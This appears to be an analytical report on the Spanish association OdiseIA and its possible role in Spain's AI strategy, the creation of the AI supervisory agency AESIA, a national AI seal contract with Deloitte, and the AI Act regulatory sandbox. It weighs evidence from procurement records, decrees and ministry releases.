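# OdiseIA's role in Spanish AI policy: the national strategy, the supervisory agency AESIA and the regulatory sandbox

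## Strategy documents and laws: OdiseIA, the national strategy and the creation of AESIA

OdiseIA, the Observatory of the Social and Ethical Impact of Artificial Intelligence, is a Spanish non-profit association that studies the effects of artificial intelligence (AI) on society and promotes its responsible use. It was founded in September 2019. Over the following years, the Spanish government developed a national AI policy that included three projects close to OdiseIA's subject: the National Artificial Intelligence Strategy of 2020 (ENIA, from its Spanish initials); the Spanish Agency for the Supervision of Artificial Intelligence (AESIA), based in A Coruña; and a pilot sandbox in which companies tested their compliance with the European Union's AI Act under the guidance of public authorities. The Secretariat of State for Digitalisation and Artificial Intelligence (SEDIA), part of the ministry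 in charge of digital policy, ran the strategy and the sandbox, and its head presides over AESIA.

OdiseIA's role in all this is unclear. Strategy documents and laws record what the government decided and when, but seldom who persuaded it. An association can work for a government under contract, but its members can also advise the government as individuals, possibly without the association's involvement. A government can also arrive at the same ideas alone, particularly when the European institutions are promoting them.

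### The association

OdiseIA launched on 17 September 2019 at Google Campus. The Fundación Pablo VI described it as an independent association in which companies, universities, institutions and private individuals would work together for the good use of AI. Idoia Salazar, a journalist and lecturer at CEU San Pablo University, co-founded OdiseIA and became its president. The first board also included Richard Benjamins, who led work on responsible AI at the telecommunications company Telefónica; Asunción Gómez, a professor of computer science and AI; Ángel Gómez de Ágreda, a colonel and cybersecurity specialist; the journalist Mar Cabra; Mónica Villas, an engineer who had worked at IBM; and Jesús Avezuela, director general of the Fundación Pablo VI.

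Two senior officials attended OdiseIA's launch: Francisco Polo, the Secretary of State for Digital Advancement, and Rafael Rodrigo Montero, who coordinated science policy at the Ministry of Science. The government therefore knew of OdiseIA from its first day, but the officials' presence is weak evidence of anything more, since officials attend many launches.

Some of the ties to the government are older than the association. In November 2017 the government convened nine experts to prepare a white paper on AI, and Asunción Gómez was one of them, according to the Ministerio de Energía, Turismo y Agenda Digital's *Constituido el Grupo de Sabios sobre Inteligencia Artificial y Big Data* (2017). Another was Nuria Oliver, who later took part in the event at which OdiseIA presented its plans for 2020.

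Little is known about how the association paid for its early work. Punt TIC, a Catalan government website, advertised a crowdfunding campaign under the slogan #SumateaOdiseIA and promised that the contributions would make OdiseIA an independent association. The launch announcement had already called it independent, so the promise presumably referred to financial independence, with many small donors in place of a few large ones. The Fundación Pablo VI reported that OdiseIA also signed an agreement with CEU San Pablo University for joint research and training, though this is not evidence of income.

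At the event on its plans for 2020, OdiseIA said it wanted to advise companies, public bodies and universities. Avezuela also argued for regulation. He said that technology crosses borders and is hard to restrain, but that "the state cannot give up regulating it" and should provide legal certainty and put technology at the service of the individual. This was an early call for regulation from a member of OdiseIA's board, though not quite from OdiseIA itself, since the Fundación Pablo VI, where Avezuela was director general, reported the words as his own in an article about him. Nothing in its account of the speech points to a supervisory agency, a quality mark or a sandbox.

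### The 2020 strategy and its contributors

The government began work on an AI strategy before OdiseIA existed. In March 2019 the Ministry of Science presented a research strategy for AI, and in October it followed this with a map of Spain's capabilities in the field. It also met companies and social partners. The national strategy, ENIA, builds on that work (Gobierno de España, 2020). On 8 July 2020 the economy ministry created an AI Advisory Council of experts. In the founding order, *Orden ETD/670/2020*, published in the official gazette (BOE, 2020), the ministry described the strategy as already at a very advanced stage. OdiseIA was then not yet ten months old, so it had had fairly little time in which it could have shaped the text.

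The strategy is dated November 2020. Prime Minister Pedro Sánchez presented it on 2 December, according to La Moncloa's *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2020), a news item from his office. A later progress report, the Gobierno de España's *Informe sobre los avances en la Estrategia Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial* (2023), gives 9 December as the publication date. The strategy covers 2020 to 2025 and contains thirty measures under six "axes": research and innovation, skills and talent, data and computing infrastructure, the use of AI in companies, its use in public administration, and an ethical and legal framework.

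The state planned to invest €600 million between 2021 and 2023, alongside a public-private venture fund called Next Tech, and hoped to attract about €3.3 billion in private money. The draft 2021 budget allocated €330 million to AI and the data economy, according to ESMARTCITY (2020), a Spanish news site on smart cities.

Only the sixth axis deals mainly with ethics and regulation. Its five measures are:

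- **Measure 26:** a national quality seal for AI, with a catalogue of measures to supplement European certification.
- **Measure 27:** observatories to assess the ethics, legality and social impact of the algorithmic systems that public administrations use.
- **Measure 28:** a Charter of Digital Rights.
- **Measure 29:** a national model for the governance of AI ethics, through the AI Advisory Council.
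- **Measure 30:** forums for dialogue between government, science, the private sector and civil society.

The government also mentions sandboxes in the fifth axis, as one way to encourage AI through regulation. Both the seal and the sandbox appear in a 2020 government text, at least as intentions.

The sixth axis of ENIA is close to what OdiseIA works on, but European policy explains the overlap more simply than the association's influence does. The government presents ENIA as part of a commitment shared with its European partners, and it cites the European Commission's February 2020 white paper on AI and the OECD's recommendation on AI. Trustworthy AI, human oversight and certification were already on the European agenda, so Spain did not need a domestic association to suggest them.

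The last page of the Gobierno de España's *Estrategia Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial* (2020) lists the contributors. SEDIA wrote the strategy with help from a working group from 22 ministries, and the only entry under "external bodies" is the working subgroups of the AI Advisory Council. OdiseIA is not listed, and no document has come to light that records a contribution by the association to the drafting or to a consultation. This is evidence against a formal role, but weaker evidence against an informal one, because the acknowledgements list institutions, not people. A member of OdiseIA who sat in one of the subgroups or talked to an official would not appear in them.

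SEDIA called ENIA a living document and said that citizens could send comments after its publication, that the Advisory Council would analyse them, and that new versions would follow within two years.

Other civil society groups left a record of their involvement with Measure 27. From 2022 more than 40 organisations wrote open letters asking the government to respect rights and transparency when public bodies use algorithms. SEDIA met one group, IA Ciudadana, in September 2022 and again in May 2023. According to a proposal for the observatory on the Portal de la Transparencia, the government's transparency website, SEDIA promised at those meetings to develop an Observatory of the Social Impact of Algorithms, which would answer to AESIA. The promise does not show that the observatory was created, and the organisations had an interest in describing it generously. Still, there are letters, meeting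 dates and a commitment on a specific measure, whereas nothing comparable has surfaced for OdiseIA and ENIA.

The Council of Ministers approved the next national strategy on 14 May 2024, three and a half years after ENIA, with three axes instead of six. *AESIA*, a Gobierno de España slide presentation from June 2024, lists them: build up the foundations of AI (supercomputers, data storage, talent and ALIA, a family of public AI models); spread its use in the public and private sectors, with attention to cybersecurity; and promote transparent, responsible and humanistic AI.

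For this report, the most important change between the two strategies is that Spain acquired an AI regulator. In 2020 the government left the governance of AI ethics to an advisory council, and none of ENIA's thirty measures provides for a supervisory agency. In the third axis of the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública's *Estrategia IA 2024* (2024), one of the main lines of work, "lever 8", is to develop AESIA's functions. The agency is to act as a "think and do tank" on AI, supervise its use, and play an international role.

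### How AESIA came about

It did so because of European law. The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sorts AI systems into four levels of risk, from prohibited uses to minimal risk. Makers of high-risk systems, such as those used to recruit and assess staff or judge creditworthiness, must manage risks, maintain data quality, keep technical documentation and records, provide transparency and human oversight, and make the system robust and secure. Makers of limited-risk systems have only transparency duties. General-purpose models have separate rules, which the European AI Office enforces. For other systems, each member state needs national authorities to monitor the market and a single point of contact for the European institutions. The Spanish government gave both tasks to AESIA.

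The Act was still a proposal when Spain's budget law for 2022, of 28 December 2021, authorised the government to promote a law creating the agency. The budget included €5 million to start it. ESMARTCITY reported that the government wanted Spain to be the first country in the Union with an authority of this kind.

The government next chose a seat for the agency, which did not yet legally exist. It reasoned that an early decision would help a cluster of specialists form around the agency. Under a procedure of March 2022, a consultative commission chaired by the Ministry of Territorial Policy drew up criteria, and regional and local authorities proposed towns. They could also offer buildings, money or support for staff who moved. From 16 candidacies, the commission unanimously favoured A Coruña, and the Council of Ministers confirmed the choice on 5 December 2022. ESMARTCITY listed the reasons: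 the international projects of Galician university research centres, the prospect of cooperation with northern Portugal, a planned programme on AI and the languages of Spain, and the wish to move public bodies out of the capital. An ethics association seems unlikely to have had a role in this decision.

Sixteen days later, on 21 December 2022, a law to promote start-up companies (Law 28/2022) provided for AESIA's creation. The agency's statute followed on 22 August 2023, in the BOE's *Real Decreto 729/2023* (2023). The ministers of finance and of economic affairs proposed the decree. Its preamble justifies it by member states' duty under the future AI Act to select a supervisory authority, and by Spain's commitments in its recovery plan, of which ENIA was a part. The preamble refers to a report from the legal service and the other legally required reports used in preparing the text, but does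 not mention OdiseIA or any other association.

Carlos Francisco Ruiz de Toledo Rodríguez, a civil servant and deputy director general in SEDIA, appears as "responsible for the AESIA project" in a journal article by Artero Muñoz, Ruiz de Toledo Rodríguez and Mairal Medina (2023). His role suggests that the design of the agency was ordinary ministerial work, though it does not rule out outside advice.

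The statute gave the governing council three months to form and required it to appoint a director at its first session, but the first appointment took longer. SEDIA opened the selection on 8 April 2024 and received 106 applications. The council appointed Ignasi Belda on 12 June, according to the Ministry for Digital Transformation and Public Function's *The Governing Council of AESIA appoints Ignasi Belda as Director-General* (2024). Belda has doctorates in AI and in technology law, had run the Barcelona Science Park and had founded a company that makes a device for detecting colorectal polyps. The ministry's profile of him lists no connection to OdiseIA. A committee of experts assessed a selection of the candidates and advised AESIA's president, but the ministry did not name the committee's members in the announcement, so it is unclear from the announcement whether anyone in OdiseIA's circle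 was involved.

A few days later, on 20 and 21 June, the government gathered another group of advisers, the International Advisory Council on AI, in Madrid. One of its tasks was to advise on the start of AESIA's activities, according to the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública's *España constituye el Consejo Asesor Internacional de Inteligencia Artificial* (2024).

AESIA's first employees worked from home. In February 2025 they moved into temporary offices in the Casa de Veeduría, in the centre of A Coruña, where the governing council met on 14 February (AESIA, 2025). The city had handed over the agency's permanent seat, La Terraza, but it was still being renovated. Belda has since left the post of director general, which Alberto Gago Fernández held by April 2026, according to a list of advisory committee members from the Gobierno de España.

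### Powers and governing bodies

AESIA is a public body with its own legal personality, its own assets and autonomy in its management. It supervises and inspects AI systems and can impose penalties where European rules provide for them. Its functions also include advising, training, studying social impact, promoting testing environments and setting up a voluntary certification scheme for private organisations. The statute leaves powers over medical products with the health ministry and the medicines agency, and powers over employment with the labour ministry and its inspectorate.

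AESIA's voluntary functions are the closest to OdiseIA's work. In the preamble to the agency's statute, the government expected AESIA to supervise on a voluntary basis until the European rules arrived, using quality and responsibility seals much like the national AI seal in ENIA's measure 26. A year later, AESIA's first plan of action, the *Memoria y Plan Inicial de Actuación* (2024), lists voluntary evaluation frameworks and codes of conduct in place of the statute's certification framework. It also adds tasks that are not on the statute's list, including an AI safety institute to study the technical, systemic and ethical risks of AI with similar institutes abroad.

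AESIA's autonomy is mainly managerial. The head of SEDIA is its president by law. The governing council has nine members: the president, the director, four representatives of the ministry to which AESIA belongs, one each from the finance and industry ministries, and one expert representing the wider AI community. The minister appoints the ordinary members. The council decides by majority, with the president breaking ties, and appoints the director on the president's proposal. Below the council are a control commission and the executive side. The latter consists of the director, a general secretariat and two subdirectorates, one for reports and testing infrastructure and the other for certification, trends, coordination and training.

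This arrangement gives an outside organisation few formal routes into the agency. One is the expert's seat, which carries one vote in nine. The AI Advisory Council and another advisory body, the Permanent Commission for the Digitalisation of the Economy, the Administration and Citizens, jointly propose who fills it. The governing council can also set up working groups of independent experts, with or without pay, and the agency can sign contracts and agreements with private bodies. The statute regulates these routes but not how they are used, so evidence on OdiseIA's relations with the agency has to come from appointments and contracts.

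### The AI bill

The government wrote AESIA's statute in 2023, when the law it serves, the AI Act, was still a proposal. The drafters therefore added a catch-all clause under which AESIA would also take on any function that later national or European rules gave it.

The national part of those rules is a law on the good use and governance of AI. The government approved a first draft in March 2025 to adapt Spanish law to the Act, and invited comments by email until 26 March, as ESMARTCITY (2025) reported. It approved the bill on 26 May 2026. Because of the catch-all, such a law can give AESIA further duties without rewriting its statute. The 2025 hearing was open to any interested person or organisation, including OdiseIA. If OdiseIA made a written submission, comparing it with the draft and the approved bill would give far better evidence of any influence than the wording of the law alone.

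## Procurement records: the contract for a national AI seal

The firmest evidence of OdiseIA's work for the government is a contract. On 20 July 2023 the Ministry of Economic Affairs and Digital Transformation, to which SEDIA then belonged, hired a joint venture of OdiseIA and the consultancy Deloitte to develop a national AI seal. The *Anuncio de formalización de contratos* (2023), published in the official gazette (BOE), records the award to "UTE Deloitte - Odiseia" at a price of €1,644,628. OdiseIA took part as an association, not through a member acting as an individual.

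### The joint venture

A UTE (*unión temporal de empresas*, or temporary union of companies) is a joint venture that Spanish law lets organisations form for a single job. It has no legal personality. Its members are jointly liable for the whole contract, so if one fails to do its part, the client can demand it from the others. They appoint one representative to deal with the client, and they need not formally create the UTE until they have won the contract. The name often identifies the members and the job. For example, an award notice in TED (2026), the European Union's procurement journal, lists a UTE of two Deloitte companies whose official name ends in a contract file number.

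OdiseIA had good reason to look for a large partner. The tender notice, the BOE's *Anuncio de licitación* (2023), required bidders to prove their annual turnover, past work and technical equipment, and left the exact thresholds to the tender specifications. When the ministry published the notice in January 2023, OdiseIA was little more than three years old, and early on it had asked the public for donations. It would probably have struggled to qualify alone for a contract of this size, but the members of a UTE can pool their turnover and experience. The ministry received five bids across the tender's two lots and classed none of them as coming from a small or medium-sized company, so the conditions may have discouraged small organisations.

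Deloitte's interest in the partnership is harder to establish, but the scoring rules suggest a reason. The ministry weighted price at 70%, staff and technical resources at 70%, and the written proposal at 30%. Since these add up to 170%, price and resources presumably shared a single block of 70%. AI ethics specialists could then have earned the bid points both as staff and by improving the written proposal. This is an inference from the rules; neither partner gave it as an explanation.

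The award notice gives one price for the UTE with no breakdown between its members, so it is unclear how much of the €1.64 million went to OdiseIA or which partner did which tasks. The UTE's address, Plaza Pablo Ruiz Picasso 1 in Madrid, is that of Deloitte's offices, which suggests that Deloitte handled the administration. Its partner may still have written the substance, or Deloitte may have done nearly everything itself and used the partner mainly for its name. Even a tenth of the price, about €164,000, would have been a considerable sum for a young association. Such a payment would also have made the ministry a client of an organisation that comments on the ministry's policies, which is a reason for some caution about OdiseIA's later praise or criticism of them.

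### The tender and the price

The ministry's contracting board ran the tender, file number 2022EtL00040, as an open procedure, in which any qualified organisation may bid. The tender's title covers plans on the impact of AI, the development of a seal, and studies of "experimentation environments" for AI systems. The ministry divided the work into two lots. Lot 1 consisted of a national plan to protect vulnerable groups in relation to AI and a plan to raise awareness of AI and trust in it. Lot 2 was the development of the seal.

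NTT Data Spain, the Spanish arm of a Japanese technology services group, won lot 1 on the same day that the UTE won lot 2, according to the BOE's *Anuncio de formalización de contratos* (2023) for lot 1. Lot 1 was at least as close to OdiseIA's field as the seal was. Its protection plan was to cover labour and social rights and the needs of women, and its awareness plan was to include a survey of public attitudes every two years. The ministry did not name the two losing bidders, so it is unclear whether OdiseIA also took part in a bid for lot 1.

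The money came from the European Union's recovery funds, through the part of Spain's recovery plan that financed ENIA. The Spanish government had set aside €500 million for that part, according to its *Componente 16 Estrategia Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial*. The seal contract was important for OdiseIA, but it amounted to only about 0.3% of that sum.

The ministry estimated the value of the whole tender at €4,316,966.46. It estimated lot 1 at €1,662,615.46, according to TED's *Research and development consultancy services* (2023). That leaves €2,654,351 for lot 2.

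| | Lot 1: two impact plans | Lot 2: national AI seal |
|---|---|---|
| Winner | NTT Data Spain | Deloitte–OdiseIA UTE |
| Number of bids | 3 | 2 |
| Estimated value | €1,662,615 | €2,654,351 (by subtraction) |
| Highest bid | €1,662,200 | €1,851,398 |
| Winning bid | €1,074,050 | €1,644,628 |
| Winning bid below estimate | 35% | 38% |

These comparisons hold only if all the figures treat value added tax (VAT) in the same way, and almost certainly all of them exclude it. Spanish procurement law defines a contract's estimated value without VAT. The BOE does not specify whether the bids include VAT, but its figure for NTT Data's bid matches the one that TED labels as excluding it. Adding Spain's standard 21% VAT to the UTE's bid for lot 2 gives €1,989,999.88, twelve cents short of €1.99 million, so the partners seem to have chosen a round total including VAT and worked backwards.

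The UTE's bid was about 11% below its only rival's and 38% below the ministry's estimate. The losing bid was also well below the estimate, by 30%, so the ministry may have estimated high. In lot 1, by contrast, one company bid within €416 of the estimate and lost to a bid 35% lower.

The cheapest bid won in both lots, so the award is poor evidence that the ministry particularly wanted OdiseIA. Price may have decided the result, although the UTE could also have scored higher on staff and on its proposal. Nothing in the award suggests that the ministry designed the tender around the association, though there was little competition for the seal, with only two bidders.

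The procedure took about a year. The ministry announced its plans in October 2022 and at first set 1 February 2023 as the deadline for bids. On 31 January it sent a second tender notice, which suggests a correction or an extension. NTT Data's contract dates from 10 October 2023, and a week later the ministry sent the gazette its notice of the UTE's contract.

These delays left the contractors with less time. The contract was planned to last 30 months but had to end before 31 December 2025 whenever it started, probably because the European funds were available only until 2026. If the UTE signed at about the same time as NTT Data, it had less than 27 months. The AI Act was also still a proposal when the work began, so the UTE had to design a seal to complement unfinished rules.

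### The purpose of the seal

The government decided to create a seal long before it hired anyone to develop it. The seal was measure 26 of ENIA in 2020, and the recovery plan turned the measure into a project. In that plan, the government proposed a certification system for trustworthy AI products and services, and tools to help developers meet the criteria. It wanted the seal to be compatible with the European rules, whose first draft it expected in March 2021, and to refer to Spain's strengths in AI. Its examples of these were respect for Spanish grammar in algorithms and alignment with a national programme for energy-efficient "green algorithms". Neither has much to do with protecting people from harmful systems, and at this stage the seal was partly a way of promoting Spanish industry.

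By May 2023 the Spanish government had narrowed the seal's purpose. In its progress report on ENIA, it reserved the seal for systems outside the AI Act's high-risk requirements, where a national mark would not duplicate European law. Companies would apply voluntarily, to show customers and users that their systems were ethical, non-discriminatory and reliable.

According to the report, the project was also to produce technical standards for systems to meet and an accreditation framework, which would presumably settle who could check compliance. Companies would get good-practice guides and self-assessment tools, and the project would provide publicity and training about the seal.

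Before the UTE started, the government had already decided to create a seal, make it voluntary and apply it to certain systems. But no one can check whether a system is "ethical" or "non-discriminatory" until someone decides, for example, which groups a developer must compare when testing for discrimination, how large a difference is acceptable, and what documents count as proof. If the UTE drafted the standards, its members made at least the first proposals on such questions. OdiseIA could then have had real influence over the content of the policy, though not over the decision to have it, and the ministry could still have rejected or rewritten the drafts.

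A month after the award, the government treated seals as a temporary measure until the European rules arrived, in the preamble to AESIA's statute (BOE, *Real Decreto 729/2023, de 22 de agosto*, 2023). The seal in the progress report, however, would have remained useful after the AI Act applied, because it was meant for systems not covered by the Act's high-risk requirements. The government did not explain how the two ideas fitted together. The UTE's work probably did not influence the preamble, since the ministry reported the signed contract only in October.

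The statute may nonetheless have created a direct link between OdiseIA and AESIA, because one provision transfers to the agency the rights and obligations under existing contracts in its field. That field includes voluntary certification, so AESIA could have replaced the ministry as the UTE's client once the agency began operating in 2024. But the provision is general and does not mention the seal contract, and the ministry was to keep paying AESIA's expenses until the agency had its own budget. Invoices or correspondence from 2024 and 2025 would show who supervised the work.

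### What became of the seal

It is unclear whether the UTE completed the seal or whether any company received one. The award notices date from the start of the contract, and the even earlier progress report lists plans. Better evidence would be a published standard, a list of accredited assessors, a register of certified systems, or the ministry's formal acceptance of the work.

The government's 2024 publications give some reason to doubt that the national AI seal survived. AESIA's first plan of action contains no certification framework, which could mean that the agency had dropped the seal. It could also mean that AESIA intended to use the UTE's standards in another form, since criteria written for a seal can serve in the voluntary evaluation frameworks that the plan includes. The English version of the 2024 strategy, from the Gobierno de España, includes a "Sustainable AI seal", but places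 it under data storage and sustainability, next to measures on data centres. This appears to be a separate environmental mark, so it should not count as proof that the national AI seal survived.

### The sandbox in the tender's title

The tender's title includes "experimentation environments", a common Spanish description of a sandbox, so OdiseIA may also have worked on the sandbox under this contract. However, neither lot has the phrase in its name.

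The Spanish government's progress report further connects the sandbox and the seal. It lists them separately, but gives them a joint budget of €4.3 million and links both to the same record on the state's procurement platform. Both entries describe the tender as awarded, two months before the official award date, although the report's budget table still lists the item as in progress. Perhaps officials already knew the likely winners. The joint budget matches the estimated value of the whole tender, including the two plans in lot 1, so it doesn't reliably show how much the government meant to spend on either project.

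The tender probably paid for some work related to the sandbox, but it is much less clear who did that work. The procurement codes are weak evidence that it was NTT Data, because lot 1 has the code for research and development consultancy, which suits studies, while lot 2 has one for consultancy on computer auditing. The estimates are weak evidence against this. Lot 2 was worth about 60% more than the two plans in lot 1 together, which may mean that it contained additional tasks, although a complete certification scheme could also explain the difference. The specifications set out the tasks in each lot and could settle the question. Without them, the seal contract is not proof that the government hired OdiseIA to design or run the sandbox.

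Whether OdiseIA has held other public contracts is also unclear. A search for the association's name alone could miss contracts awarded to a UTE, which has its own tax number, and contracts on which OdiseIA was a subcontractor, since the award notice may name only the main contractor. Grants and collaboration agreements follow different procedures and appear in different registers. The seal contract is therefore the only confirmed case of paid work for the ministry, though there may be others.

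## Programme records: how the sandbox ran and who advised it

The seal contract does not show whether OdiseIA also worked on the AI sandbox. The sandbox has its own records, including a royal decree, the documents of a call for applications, press releases and a list of 40 expert advisers. These show fairly well who officially took part from 2025 onwards, but contain much less about who prepared the programme before then.

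### The decree and the call

The government set the sandbox's rules in the BOE's *Real Decreto 817/2023* of 8 November 2023. The AI Act was still under negotiation, so SEDIA used the Council of the European Union's November 2022 position as its reference text. The aim was to learn how companies could meet the requirements for high-risk systems and to turn that experience into guides, especially for small and medium-sized companies. By starting early, Spain could also offer its results to the European Commission and standards bodies while they were still working out the details.

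The sandbox offered companies only advice, without the temporary exemptions from certain rules that some sandboxes grant. Participants still had to obey data protection, labour and product law, remained liable for damage they caused through negligence, and received no money.

The preamble lists the bodies that reported on the draft: the economy ministry's technical secretariat, the ministries of industry, the interior and justice, the Spanish Data Protection Agency (AEPD) and the competition authority. OdiseIA is not among them. It may have commented when the economy ministry put the draft on its website for consultation, but the preamble does not list the respondents.

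More than a year passed between the decree and the first call. SEDIA had opened pre-registration for companies and experts before the decree, in October 2023 (ESMARTCITY, 2023). Members of OdiseIA could have registered then, and SEDIA could have consulted some of the experts long before it formally appointed any.

The call came out on 20 December 2024. The AI Act was law by then, and the Ministry for Digital Transformation and Public Service, which now included SEDIA, said SEDIA could test the Act's own requirements. The high-risk rules were not yet in application, but the government expected them to apply from 2 August 2026. SEDIA extended the application deadline from 23 to 30 January 2025 after a technical fault.

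Companies and public bodies could apply with a high-risk system they had developed, if they had a sufficient link to Spain, such as a permanent establishment. The system had to be on the market or close to it. Organisations that used the system could take part alongside its developer, and each application had to include at least one small or medium-sized company or start-up. The decree also allowed general-purpose and foundation models, but SEDIA left them out of this call.

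### The selection

SEDIA received 44 applications and scored them out of 100. The Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública's *Convocatoria de acceso al entorno controlado de pruebas* (2025), a slide presentation for applicants, gives the weights. Social, business or public impact was worth 30 points, the type of organisation 25, innovation 20 and the written proposal 10. Explainability, maturity and alignment with the Charter of Digital Rights were worth five points each. The two criteria closest to OdiseIA's subject, explainability and digital rights, were together worth less than half as much as the type of organisation. SEDIA seems to have designed the call more to help small firms comply than to find the most ethical systems.

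The provisional results in the ministry's *Propuesta de resolución de la convocatoria* (2025) of 3 April list 12 successful applications and 29 unsuccessful ones. Three of the 44 file numbers are missing. SEDIA may have treated those applications as withdrawn, as the decree required when an applicant did not correct defects within ten days.

SEDIA chose up to two systems per sector, then added one for variety because separate European rules cover in vitro diagnostics. Because of the sector limit, Galicia's health service was rejected with 67.5 points in the crowded medical sector, while Shakers Global Solutions won a place with 54.0 in employment. The table combines these scores with the descriptions in the ministry's *El Gobierno pone en marcha el primer entorno de pruebas* (2025).

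| Sector | Participant | Use of the system | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essential services | Dedomena | Credit scoring from bank transactions | 77.0 |
| Essential services | Galician technology research foundation | Processing transcripts of emergency calls | 65.5 |
| Biometrics | Veridas | Age checks at vending machines | 78.9 |
| Biometrics | Herta Security | Facial recognition in crowds | 72.1 |
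| Employment | Adevinta Jobs | Ranking job applicants on InfoJobs | 77.1 |
| Employment | Shakers | Matching freelancers with projects | 54.0 |
| Critical infrastructure | Imotion Analytics | Monitoring transport sites | 81.5 |
| Critical infrastructure | Loradix | Cybersecurity in electricity distribution | 71.1 |
| Machinery | Airbus Operations | Answering questions about operating instructions | 63.3 |
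| Medical devices | Tucuvi | Monitoring patients by telephone | 69.6 |
| Medical devices | Bit&Brain | Treating and preventing sleep problems | 68.2 |
| In vitro diagnostics | Made of Genes | Estimating the risk of metabolic disease | 60.5 |

SEDIA rejected nine applications because the documents did not show that the system was high-risk. These companies may have misunderstood the legal category, which would support the case for guides, or they may have hoped for free consultancy.

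No system came from education, migration or justice. SEDIA received five applications in these fields, but all failed to reach the minimum scores or meet the definition of a high-risk system. The pilot therefore gave no direct experience with, for example, systems that assess students' work or asylum applications, where mistakes can do serious harm.

### From training to self-assessment

The ministry planned the work in five phases and later described it as three: training and consultancy, analysis and adaptation of the systems, and verification of compliance. It announced that the work would start in April 2025.

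For the first phase, SEDIA planned classes on each requirement and lectures by experts. It also promised participants preliminary versions of the technical guides. In the second phase, each participant was to compare its system with the requirements, identify the gaps, and agree with SEDIA on a plan with tasks, staff and a timetable. The participant then had about six months to make the changes.

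The third phase began with a self-assessment, in which the participant declared that its system met the agreed requirements and submitted the technical documentation. SEDIA examined the documents and, if satisfied, invited the participant to present and defend its assessment. If not, the participant had three months to correct the problems or leave the programme. The phase also called for a simulated conformity assessment by AESIA or other bodies (a rehearsal of the formal check under the AI Act) and a plan for monitoring the system once it was in use.

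The requirement for automatic records of events can be illustrated with Adevinta's InfoJobs system, which ranks applicants by how well their CVs match a vacancy. Adevinta would first have checked whether the system recorded enough to reconstruct how it produced a ranking. If it did not, the company would have added the missing records to its plan, changed the software, tested it, and described the result in its documentation. This example is based on the programme's rules, not on what Adevinta actually did. The information that companies supplied was confidential, so the details of their work are hard to obtain.

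The Ministry for Digital Transformation and Public Service called the last phase "verification" in *El Gobierno concluye con éxito el primer Sandbox de inteligencia artificial* (2026), its press release for the closing event on 12 June 2026. Another version of the release referred to "support" for compliance instead. "Support" fits the rules better, because the self-assessment had no effect outside the sandbox and the ministry warned that taking part did not mean that a system had passed a conformity assessment.

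### Results and cost

Eleven of the 12 systems finished, and their developers received diplomas at the closing event. The ministry did not name the twelfth in its announcement or explain what happened to it. Under the decree, a participant could withdraw for good reason, and SEDIA could remove one that failed to do the agreed work.

The ministry's figures for small firms are inconsistent. In April 2025 it expected up to 18 small and medium-sized companies and six start-ups at the first meeting, including one French organisation. In one version of the 2026 release, it attributed all 44 applications to 18 such companies, six start-ups and a French company. That makes 25 organisations, but the list of results names more than 25 different applicants. The 2025 account is more plausible. The 24 small firms were probably the participants and their partners, since one application could include several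 firms.

The cost is even harder to establish. One version of the closing release gives an investment of about €4.3 million from Spain's recovery plan, but the other omits the figure. That amount matches the estimated value of the whole seal tender.

The sums do not quite match, so this may not be the same money. The two winning bids in the tender came to €2.72 million, or about €3.29 million with VAT. If the government actually spent €4.3 million on the sandbox, at least some of the money must have come from elsewhere, unless the value of the contracts increased. Another possibility is that the ministry repeated the old joint budget for the seal and the sandbox, which would tie the sandbox more closely to the tender, though not to OdiseIA's lot in particular.

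Outside contractors took part. In its first guide for companies, AESIA (2025) credits the participants, the authorities, the expert advisers and "technical assistance", a common Spanish term for contracted support. It does not name the contractors. They could include Deloitte, OdiseIA or NTT Data, which won the other lot, but they could also be entirely different companies.

### The guides

The programme's main product is a set of guides, which AESIA put on its website in December 2025. The ministry's *El Gobierno facilita a las empresas guías de apoyo* (2025) lists two introductory guides, 13 technical ones on subjects such as risk management, data governance, transparency and cybersecurity, and a set of checklists. In an August 2026 overview, the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública (2026) counted 16 guides. It may have counted the checklists as the sixteenth,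 or AESIA may have added a guide in the meantime.

The guides are not binding and do not replace the European standards for high-risk systems, which were not ready. AESIA also plans to revise them after the adoption of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the AI Act. The guides could still matter in practice, because companies assess their own compliance for most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk. These companies have good reason to follow advice from the authority that may later inspect them.

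It is less clear how much the sandbox contributed to the guides. SEDIA had planned to give participants preliminary versions at the start, so the pilot served partly to correct existing drafts. Comparing the preliminary and final versions would show what the companies and advisers changed. Knowing who wrote the first drafts would be just as useful, since an outside organisation could have had more influence then than in later meetings.

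There is little evidence for the ministry's claim that the pilot was a success. The twelve participants were volunteers chosen partly for the quality of their proposals, so their experience reveals little about how an ordinary company would cope. The ministry's announcements did not report how many hours or euros the companies spent on compliance, or how many faults they found in their systems. Those figures would be more useful to other companies than the claim that Spain was first in Europe.

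There is no known independent evaluation of the sandbox. The ministry reported that a European report on the Digital Decade had recognised the project as pioneering, and that a representative of the European AI Office had praised it at the closing event. The AI Office is part of the European Commission, which collaborated on the pilot, so its praise is not independent. The competition authority is more independent, but it reviewed the draft decree, before there were any results.

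The decree requires SEDIA to publish a report with conclusions, good practices and recommendations. When the ministry closed the programme, it announced that AESIA would distribute the guides and good practices and open new sandboxes under the 2026 AI bill, but it did not mention such a report.

### The expert advisers

The decree also provided for a group of independent specialists. Article 27 allowed SEDIA to choose people with present or past positions in universities, professional bodies, companies or "associations of another kind". OdiseIA is such an association, so its members were eligible. The specialists were to explain how to apply the requirements, help participants with their self-assessments, and suggest improvements to the guides.

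SEDIA named 40 people, half of them women, in the ministry's *Resolución de la Secretaria de Estado de Digitalización e Inteligencia Artificial* (2025). SEDIA's head, María González Veracruz, signed it on 8 June 2025. The 40 were unpaid, had to sign a confidentiality agreement, and had to be independent of the participants. Article 27 did not require independence from the ministry's contractors, so OdiseIA's part in the seal contract would not by itself have excluded its members.

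Idoia Salazar, OdiseIA's president, has described a role for herself in the sandbox, but she is not on the list. Her absence is good evidence that she was not one of the original Article 27 advisers. She may still have had a different role, or joined the advisers later, since SEDIA reserved the right to enlarge the group or replace its members.

The list of 40 does include Asunción Gómez-Pérez, very probably the Asunción Gómez who sat on OdiseIA's first board. SEDIA's resolution gave no affiliations, so it is unclear whether she still belonged to OdiseIA in 2025, and nothing suggests that she represented it. The government also did not need OdiseIA to find her, since its 2017 expert group on AI included an Asunción Gómez.

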